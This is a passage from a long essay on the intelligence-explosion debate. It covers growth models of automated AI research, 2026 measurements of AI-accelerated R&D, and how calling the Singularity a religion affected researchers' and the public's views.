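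If AI systems can do all the research, R grows in proportion to A, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when algorithms become twice as efficient. The equation becomes dA/dt = A^(φ+λ). If φ + λ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity in a finite time. When φ is below 1, this condition is equivalent to r = λ/(1 − φ) being greater than 1, where r is the number of times the algorithms double in quality for each doubling of research effort.

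The table takes λ as 1 and counts the first doubling as one unit of time.

| r | φ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.19 | 2 | 4.8 | 24.6 |

At r = 1.25, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 times as long as the first. At r = 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. Progress still never stops, but a thousandfold improvement takes more than four times as long as at r = 1.25. In reality, r would have to fall below 1 eventually, because no algorithm can be improved forever.

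Ideas get harder to find in both the top and bottom rows, since φ is below 1 in each. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for this. Yudkowsky assumed in 1996 that ideas do not get harder to find. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, he describes computers that design computers, with speed doubling after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. If λ is 1, the doubling time halves at every step only if φ is also 1.

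### Thorstad's case for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University went further than the fideism charge by attacking the growth assumptions directly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants that machines might approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent. He points out that growth which looks explosive often slows. A model published in 1960 closely fitted the growth of the world's population, but when extended, its curve reached infinity in 2026.

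His first reason for doubt is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He also argues that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold.

But the example of chips supports Thorstad less than it seems to, because chip research became much less productive while r remained well above 1. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors, and r was about 5. Chips never set off an explosion because the extra transistors did not do the research. Returns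 in drug research look far worse, and nobody knows which field AI research will resemble.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He adds that energy, money and the laws of physics limit hardware, as the difficulty of sustaining Moore's law shows. These limits make a sustained explosion less plausible, but they still allow a burst of rapid progress, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

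His last general reason is that exponentially more computing has brought only steady, linear gains at chess, Go, weather forecasting and similar tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The doubt is reasonable, but whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

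Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticizes Chalmers's evidence. The Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it is weak evidence about whether returns will hold up over many generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

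Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, who argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the speed of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making progress. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months and becomes a thousand times more intelligent within 18 months. Thorstad accepts that the improvements Bostrom describes could happen, such as training a system on a much larger library, but he says no one has shown that they would continue for long enough.

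The best answer to Thorstad on diminishing returns came from researchers who assumed them from the start. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in 2025. Forethought, the research group behind the paper, says the evidence suggests that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far it might go. They gave about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They acknowledge that these are guesses, and both papers rely heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Both sides could be right, because the two papers describe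 a large burst of progress, while Thorstad disputes the prediction of machines orders of magnitude beyond humans.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

The model above assumes that research needs only researchers. But AI companies also test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Whitfill and Wu asked what happens if the number of AI researchers explodes while the number of chips stays the same. The extra researchers might make up for scarce chips by designing better and smaller experiments, in which case research labor and computing power are substitutes. Or they might spend their time waiting for chips, in which case the two are complements.

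The answer determines whether an explosion driven by software alone is plausible. If the two are substitutes, an explosion requires only that r be greater than 1. If they are complements, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires φ to be greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

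They estimated the relationship from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so changes in the companies' mix of the two should show how far one can replace the other. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when computing and labour are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements. Their first estimate was 2.58.

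Whitfill and Wu then adjusted for the growing size of the leading models, because testing an idea at nearly full size takes far more computing than it did a few years earlier. When they used the number of full-size experiments in place of raw computing power, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. The same data therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on which of the two measures is used.

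The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu lacked company-level figures, so they assumed that each company used a third as much computing for research as for training models. Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs. Using the wrong proportion would not matter if the true one stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be misleading.

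Eth and Davidson argued that better algorithms could relieve the bottleneck. Such improvements have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so a company with a fixed number of chips could keep running more of them. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that the company would use the better algorithms to train a more capable model, which its experiments would then have to match, so the number of full-size experiments it could run would stay the same. The disagreement therefore depends on whether small experiments can reliably predict what will work in the largest models.

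Human labour could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let the same chips do more AI research from improvements that let AI take over tasks only people could do before. If the research requires every kind of task, adding more copies of an AI that can do only half of them soon stops helping. The paper's model deliberately leaves out the computing needed for experiments.

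### What the 2026 measurements show

By 2026 AI companies were using their own models heavily in research and had begun to publish figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its average engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean better research. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models released in 2025.

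OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think that spending of this kind was probably still small compared with what the companies pay for staff and experiments. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a chart that he describes as showing that the median OpenAI researcher used almost no AI in February and about $600 worth a day by late August.

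These figures show that the companies are giving AI more work and that it is getting better at that work. An intelligence explosion depends on how much this speeds up improvement in the next model, which the figures do not measure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later models, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

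Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, made the most direct attempt to measure the feedback. They looked for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the companies add no more people or chips.

Their calculation traces a loop in which better algorithms produce better models, which in turn improve research. They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many tests, and find that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort yields about one doubling of efficiency, which puts r at about 1. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double the research effort, which is about 15 percent more research per point.

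Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than the model Anthropic had released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required the engineers to be roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was probably not accelerating by itself, although the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

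This is the best estimate available, but it could easily be wrong. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because engineers tend to overrate how much AI helps them and because writing code faster does not speed up all of research. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give at most about 4 percent a point. But the rate of algorithmic progress is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. The 9 percent would then exceed the threshold, changing the verdict from no to yes.

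The calculation also describes the current stage, when people still do much of the research. Eth and Davidson's scenario begins once AI can do all of it, so a feedback loop that is too weak in 2026 might be strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is probably strengthening for this reason, but they also expect progress to come in spurts that run out. If training a model depends equally on two algorithms and AI perfects only one, the cost of training falls by half and then stops. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick only the lower apples.

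AI might also improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making programs run faster, while the abilities that matter most to the rest of the economy improve slowly. Chalmers anticipated this in 2010, warning that programming ability might explode without other abilities doing the same.

Two of the nine economists work at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In a METR note on the paper (2026), they say that none of the evidence for an early stop is overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

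### Was "fideism" fair?

In 2012 the charge of fideism was unfair to Chalmers, who gave an argument, named the step most likely to fail, and put the probability of human-level AI at only a little better than even. The charge had more force against people who were sure that an explosion would come, because there was little evidence for the proportionality thesis beyond the story about Turing. Bringsjord and his co-authors were right that the argument had little support, but they wrongly treated it as no argument at all.

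The charge that the case rests on faith is harder to defend in 2026. Machines now do some AI research, which nobody had seen in 2012, and economists can say roughly what would have to be true for the process to sustain itself. The best estimate is that it does not yet sustain itself, so anyone who is certain of an explosion is still going beyond the evidence. Many people who take the idea seriously are not certain. In a 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the combined growth rate of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 percent.

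Believers and sceptics can now disagree about a number, and the companies hold most of the information that would settle it. Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of the data they want, starting with how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies and how much each company spends on people, experiments and AI labour. If the data showed that each better model was adding less to research than the one before, a believer who remained just as confident would be relying on faith.

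## How the religious label affected researchers and the public

There is plenty of evidence that most AI researchers had a low opinion of the Singularity for much of the period after 2005. It is much harder to show that the comparison with religion was the reason. That would take evidence that people thought worse of the claim because somebody had called it a faith. Most of the evidence cited shows only that researchers doubted the claim or disliked Kurzweil.

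### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, asked a group of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. After months of emails and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

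In August 2009, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, published its interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. They placed Kurzweil at the utopian end of popular opinion and fear of robot uprisings at the other. They suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and turn to nearer-term problems such as privacy and the criminal use of AI.

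Horvitz and Selman did not explain why the panel thought these outcomes so unlikely, beyond remarking that AI had progressed steadily and that AI scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. The panel was sceptical, but some panelists wanted more research, beginning with a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that people could work out how likely the different versions were.

The interim report does not call belief in the Singularity religious. But Horvitz, who had convened the panel, had made the comparison a few weeks earlier, when he told the *New York Times* that "technologists are replacing religion" and that their ideas echoed the Rapture. He may have doubted the Singularity first and then used the comparison to describe people who believed in it, though, and the slow progress of AI gave the panel a reason for doubt in any case.

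Kurzweil's fame may have helped prompt the panel. According to Horvitz and Selman, some panelists thought the study took place amid a sense of urgency among non-experts, and they gave *The Singularity Is Near* and the forthcoming film of it as examples. In 2014 Horvitz endowed a study at Stanford University meant to report on the effects of AI for a hundred years.

### Why the Singularity Institute changed its name

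Organizations with "Singularity" in their names had the most to lose from the word's reputation. *Suggest alternate names for the singularity*, a LessWrong post by a member of the Singularity Institute, asked for ideas for a new name. It described a potential supporter who had sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, although the summary had not mentioned them and most of the institute's staff had no firm view on them. A British friend of the member avoided the word when he talked about the risks of AI, because the people he knew thought that the Singularity of accelerating change was "a bit mental".

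One reader of the post knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another asked whether there was any rigorous evidence, since the institute was considering an expensive change based on anecdotes. A third thought the problem was the institute's people. He pointed out that two of its advisers were trying to build the kind of AI that the institute said nobody should build without first proving it safe.

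In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for the change. The institute had sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University the month before, and had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. Researchers had also said in its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The announcement did not mention religion.

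The institute became more respectable after the renaming, but it had made other changes too. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) explains that the new website reflected a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the renaming, the shift to research and better relations with AI researchers to 2011–2015, when Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute. Nobody can say how much each of them contributed to its respectability.

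These anecdotes are good evidence that the word put some researchers off. In nearly every case, though, the word made them think of Kurzweil's curves, which they considered bad science. A critic who believed that exponential trends always flatten would have reacted the same way even if nobody had joked about the Rapture.

### Bostrom and the word "singularity"

Bostrom comes closer to giving religion as a reason for avoiding the word "singularity". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that people had used it confusedly in many senses, and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He considered most of these meanings irrelevant to his argument, so he dropped the word but kept "intelligence explosion". He quoted Good's 1965 passage in full, including the condition that the machine be docile. He also told readers they did not need to accept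 any extrapolation of growth curves.

Bostrom's statement shows that a leading writer on the subject thought the religious overtones of "singularity" worth avoiding, though not that readers would have rejected his book if he had kept the word. Dropping it did not prevent the comparison with religion. Pacific Standard's review, *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, used the word in its headline, and the critic thought that Bostrom's way of sorting possible futures had "a theological cast", like quarrels over whether the Rapture comes before or after the Great Tribulation. Yet the critic thought the book's tone of warning well judged. The religious comparison was not among the main objections, which were that Bostrom offered little help in avoiding disaster and that nobody had a basis for assigning probabilities to his scenarios.

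### Eden, Dennett and the legitimacy of the debate

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who ran a small London think tank called the Sapience Project, made the strongest claim that the religious label did harm. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complained that critics were attacking the debate itself as illegitimate, when they would normally attack only the arguments. He quoted "Rapture of the Nerds" as a typical dismissal. He also cited an American think tank that called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" after they warned about AI.

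Eden also blamed films such as *The Terminator*, which had taught the public to picture a robot uprising. Serious writers on the risks of AI reject that scenario as implausible, but critics then attacked the plots of the films. The word "singularity" also had two opposite meanings. It could refer to machines that outgrow people, which might be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, or to people who merge with machines and overcome disease and ageing. Eden thought this confusion had done much to undermine the debate. The second meaning most resembles a religion, so people worried about being killed could face an insult meant for those hoping for immortality.

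Eden was a party to the quarrel, but his account of his own work suggests that the religious label did not keep researchers from debating the Singularity in respectable academic venues. He organized sessions on the subject at European conferences on computing and philosophy in 2009 and 2010. He and three colleagues then edited a book of essays for the academic publisher Springer in which supporters and critics answered one another. It included the Bringsjords' paper, which calls belief in the Singularity fideistic, and reprinted the AAAI panel's findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs (Horvitz and Selman, 2012)*.

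Other prominent critics objected to the Singularity without calling it religious. In a 2017 interview, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "the whole singularity stuff" preposterous and said that it distracted people from more pressing problems. He worried that people would come to depend on AI tools and give them more authority than they deserved. In an earlier essay, he had compared the Singularity to an urban legend. Dennett had written a well-known book explaining religion as a natural phenomenon, so he could have compared the Singularity to a religion had he thought that the best objection.

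### What researchers answered in surveys

Surveys show what researchers thought of the claim when nobody mentioned Kurzweil or the Rapture. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how soon superintelligence would follow. The table gives median answers, combining the response rates and dates in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* with results from the website of PT-AI, the conference series behind the first group.

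| Group | Response rate | Even odds of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of that | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43% | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 65% | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 10% | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29% | 2040 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 31% | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The most cited authors and the AGI enthusiasts gave the same date for human-level AI. They disagreed about what would happen next, which is what the intelligence explosion depends on. Even the most cited authors gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, although few of them expected it to arrive quickly.

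The combined figures are less reliable than they look. There were only 170 responses. More than 40 percent came from people at the AGI conferences, who had chosen to work on the subject, and only 29 came from the most cited authors. People who thought the question silly were presumably less likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, refused to take part and told Müller and Bostrom that even creating such a questionnaire was biased.

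Oren Etzioni, who had been on the AAAI panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom's figures misrepresented the field. In March 2016 he asked 193 AAAI fellows when superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would be achieved. Eighty answered. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 percent more than twenty-five years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not think superintelligence a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had not asked whether it was a threat, and that something more than twenty-five years away could still be worth preparing for. The two surveys also conflict less than Etzioni suggested, because the median date for human-level AI in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2040, 24 years after Etzioni's survey, with superintelligence following some time in the next thirty years.

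Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues ran a larger survey in 2016 and published the results in 2017. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied. Grace's team asked some respondents how likely it was that an argument based on Good's was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

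| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Using the middle value of each band gives an average of about 43 percent. The question assumed that AI already did nearly all the research, so this is not the overall chance of an explosion. It is still far from the "low likelihood" that Horvitz and Selman reported in 2009. Grace and her colleagues asked the question again in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, and slightly more than half of those asked this question gave the argument at least an even chance of being right.

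These figures only partly support Eden's claim that experts agreed far more than the public supposed. Researchers agreed that the subject was worth studying, but their answers on the intelligence explosion were spread almost evenly across the scale. The figures also do not show that researchers kept quiet for fear of ridicule. The replies were anonymous and the wording neutral, so they do not show what researchers would have been willing to say under their own names at a conference.

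Some of the doubt may come from unfamiliarity. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025 and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources. This is one of the basic arguments in writing on the dangers of superintelligence. The result is what one would expect if researchers had avoided that writing because it sounded like a cult, but specialists in any field are unfamiliar with most of what outsiders write about it.

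### Self-promotion, credentials and failed forecasts

Researchers had several reasons besides the religious comparison to think badly of the Singularity. One was that Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, made his living by selling books, lectures, food supplements and courses at Singularity University. He also graded his own forecasts generously. His self-promotion did not stop Google from hiring him as a director of engineering in December 2012.

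Missing credentials probably mattered more in universities. Yudkowsky had not attended high school or college, and he published much of his work on his own websites. Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, made much the same argument in a book from Oxford University Press and received a far warmer reception. The comparison does not isolate the effect of credentials, because Bostrom's book also came out two years after neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, which gave his readers more reason to take the subject seriously.

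The record of failed forecasts is the strongest of these rival explanations, and it predates the religious comparison. According to Bostrom, researchers in the 1940s often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and the expected date had since moved back by a year every year. Funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s. After the second collapse, investors avoided any project labelled artificial intelligence, and many academics avoided the term too. Researchers wary of their own field's name were unlikely to welcome a more ambitious term.

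Bostrom quotes Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, who complained that concern for "respectability" had held back some of his younger colleagues. Nilsson said they had finally made solid progress and did not want to risk their reputation by talking about machines as intelligent as people. His complaint covers human-level AI in general, including versions nobody had compared to a religion.

### What changed researchers' minds

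If people doubted mainly because AI did not work, opinion should have improved once it began to, even if critics kept joking about the Rapture. Selman, the panel's co-chair, gave an account that fits this in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, the mood had changed among a good fraction of researchers, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years. He added that researchers had not predicted this, and that many had given up on the neural networks responsible for it.

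His remark about outsiders suggests a social barrier as well as a scientific one, since coming from outside the field does not make a warning less true. But he did not mention religion when he explained the panel's attitude, and he did not need it to explain the change.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), found changing his mind more painful. He had treated the Singularity as worth arguing about while doubting most of it. In April 2000 he organized a public discussion at Stanford with Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy, among others. In a 2007 interview he compared Kurzweil's and Moravec's books to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could tell the good ideas from the bad. In 2008 he still thought any singularity was probably centuries away.

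The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a former student of Douglas Hofstadter, describes a 2014 meeting at Google where he told a room of engineers that he was terrified. He feared then that the human mind would turn out to be easy to imitate, and by 2023 he feared being surpassed. In an interview that summer he described a series of successes, from chess and Go to translation and finally conversation, that he had thought computers would not achieve for a very long time. He said that the human race was about to be "eclipsed and left in the dust", and that he thought about it practically every day.

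Hofstadter had known about the religious comparison for years and had spoken at the first Singularity Summit anyway. He changed his view when machines did things he had thought beyond them, though one man's change of mind proves little about a whole field. The comparison did not deter Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg either. Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit, and through it the two men met the investor Peter Thiel, who became an early backer of their company, DeepMind.

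### The public

Most of the evidence about the public concerns particular technologies, such as uploading or brain implants, and not the religious label. Geraci, one of the few scholars to discuss how the religious element affected the popularity of these ideas, thinks it helped. He argued in 2010 that biblical themes of salvation gave the popular books cultural authority. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate programme. *Transcendent Man*, the film about Kurzweil, was one of 24 that the Tribeca Film Festival chose from more than 2,200, and its tickets sold out early. After visiting Singularity University, a writer for *Popular Science* rejected the idea that the participants were "cultish" and called them "stunningly sane brainiacs".

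These examples show that the idea spread while critics were calling it a religion, but not that it spread because of its religious themes. Geraci did not compare it with a similar idea that lacked such themes, and cheap computers and a famous inventor might have drawn as large an audience without them.

For a paper published in 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal described eight common stories about AI to a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Four were hopes of immortality, ease, gratification and dominance, and four were the corresponding fears of losing one's humanity, becoming obsolete, becoming alienated from other people, and facing a robot uprising. Only two stories, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. The British public therefore liked the hope that critics find most religious, but in the form of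 longer life, which is also the aim of ordinary medicine. People who want to live longer do not necessarily want to upload their minds.

Michael Laakasuo, a psychologist at the University of Helsinki, and his colleagues published four studies of attitudes to mind uploading in 2018. Nearly a thousand participants in total read a story about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer, then judged what he had done. Those who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared strongly about moral purity condemned him more, while those who knew a lot of science fiction condemned him less. Some participants seem to have seen uploading as a violation of the body, much as certain religious believers might. The results don't suggest that they objected because uploading resembles a religion.

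A 2016 Pew Research Center survey also found that religious people were warier of human enhancement. Pew asked 4,726 American adults about three ways of enhancing healthy people: editing babies' genes, putting chips in the brain and transfusing synthetic blood. About 69 percent were worried about brain chips and 34 percent were enthusiastic; respondents could be both. Among highly religious Americans, 64 percent said gene editing would meddle with nature and cross a line, while about seven in ten of the least religious thought it was no different from other ways people have tried to better themselves.

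This makes it hard to guess what the religious label would do to public opinion. Calling the Singularity a religion implies superstition to secular readers and a false religion to devout ones. The devout may find that worse, but they were probably already opposed for other reasons. Pew's respondents also judged only three medical procedures, none of which requires belief in the Singularity.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superintelligence. It reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute's position may have influenced the wording, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. A Pew survey from the same year found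 that 73 percent of Americans thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, but no major poll appears to have asked whether people see the Singularity itself as a faith.

### The missing experiment

Finding out whether the label changes people's views would take an experiment rather than a poll, because people who already dislike an idea are more likely to accept an unflattering name for it. Researchers would give everyone the same short account of the intelligence explosion and tell half of them, chosen at random, that critics call it a religion. Both groups would then say how likely they thought an intelligence explosion was and whether scientists should study it. Any difference between the groups would have to come from the label or from chance. With about 400 people in each group, the researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference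 of ten percentage points.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the effects of the religious label. The closest is a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, which tested Dennett's complaint that talk of the singularity distracts people from more pressing problems. They showed about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that warned of AI catastrophe, described present harms such as bias and false information, or described benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is some evidence against Dennett's complaint, though it shows only the effect of a single headline.

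The same method would work for the religious label, though the results would be easier to apply to newspaper readers than to scientists. A researcher considering joining the Singularity Institute in 2005 had to think about colleagues, funders and a career, which a volunteer reading a paragraph on a screen does not. A better test for scientists would be to send reviewers grant proposals or job applications that are identical except that some include the word "Singularity".

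## The comparison extended to effective altruism and AI safety, 2014 to 2025

Before 2014, people who called the Singularity a religion were mostly mocking its hopes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, described the same event as a likely disaster, and in October Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Early in 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research. Effective altruism, a movement that grew up around Oxford from about 2009, uses evidence to work out how donations can do the most good. Its members were now adding AI risk to older causes such as mosquito nets.

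That August the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google for the website Vox and left worried that talk of AI was crowding out concern for the poor. He heard an argument there that multiplied a small chance by a vast number of future people. Bostrom had estimated that the future might hold 10⁵² human lives, most of them simulated. By that estimate, an action with one chance in 10⁴⁰ of saving them all would save 10¹² lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. Matthews objected that the same reasoning would justify giving ten dollars to a wizard who offered to cast a spell against extinction.

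His objection resembles the usual complaint about Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slim chance of infinite happiness makes it worth believing in God. It is a better argument than the jokes about the Rapture because it challenges the step from belief to action. But it fails against anyone who thinks the danger is considerable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, and a chance that large is reason for concern even without counting 10⁵² future people.

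### Cegłowski and the people in robes

Maciej Cegłowski, a Polish-American programmer who ran the bookmarking site Pinboard, made the religious comparison against AI fears at length in an October 2016 talk to web developers in Zagreb. The talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, reduced Bostrom's case to six premises. The first three are that thinking minds exist, that the brain is ordinary matter, and that many other kinds of mind are possible, some far cleverer than ours. The other three are that computers can still become much smaller and faster, that an artificial mind would work at their speed, and that it would want to improve itself. Cegłowski said that accepting all six leads to the conclusion that a machine will run out of control and cause a disaster.

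Cegłowski first attacked the argument on its merits, which he called the inside view. He said that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats, so a machine on a server might not be able to talk people into anything. He also argued that a surgeon cannot keep getting better at surgery by operating on the part of their own brain that is good at it. Intelligence, in his view, also belongs to whole societies, and Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip if they were stranded on a desert island.

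The cat is a poor stand-in for people, who understand language and can be bribed. The island is a better objection, though it applies less to a machine that can read what everybody else has written. Cegłowski also observed that trained neural networks were opaque and could be improved only by retraining them on more data, not by adjusting their parts. That was a fair description in 2016, but he did not consider that the networks might help with the retraining, as they were doing ten years later.

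Cegłowski called the second approach the outside view. In his example, strangers in robes come to your door and, within an hour, completely convince you that a UFO will arrive in two years. They also live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He argued that you should conclude they are a cult, however good their arguments seem. He was partly drawing on Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read rationalist blog. Alexander had noticed that every crackpot history he read convinced him until he read the next one, and had decided to distrust his own feeling of being convinced.

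The outside view is a sensible shortcut for people who cannot check an argument themselves, but its result depends on which group they compare the believers with. Cegłowski chose people waiting for a UFO. He had opened the same talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, a concern he called legitimate. He thought the physicists could trust their calculation because they understood nuclear reactions, whereas nobody understands the mind. That lack of understanding is an equally good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom and confident reassurances.

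Cegłowski then called the belief "a form of religion". Atheists could enjoy the comforts of faith, he said, by planning to build a god instead of believing in one. The machine would be all-powerful and all-knowing, and it would be either kind or the Devil, depending on how well the programmers had done their work. He also saw a religion's urgency and appeals for money in the belief. Earlier critics had compared Kurzweil's future to heaven. Cegłowski's comparison included a Devil, so it could apply to people who feared the machine and expected no reward.

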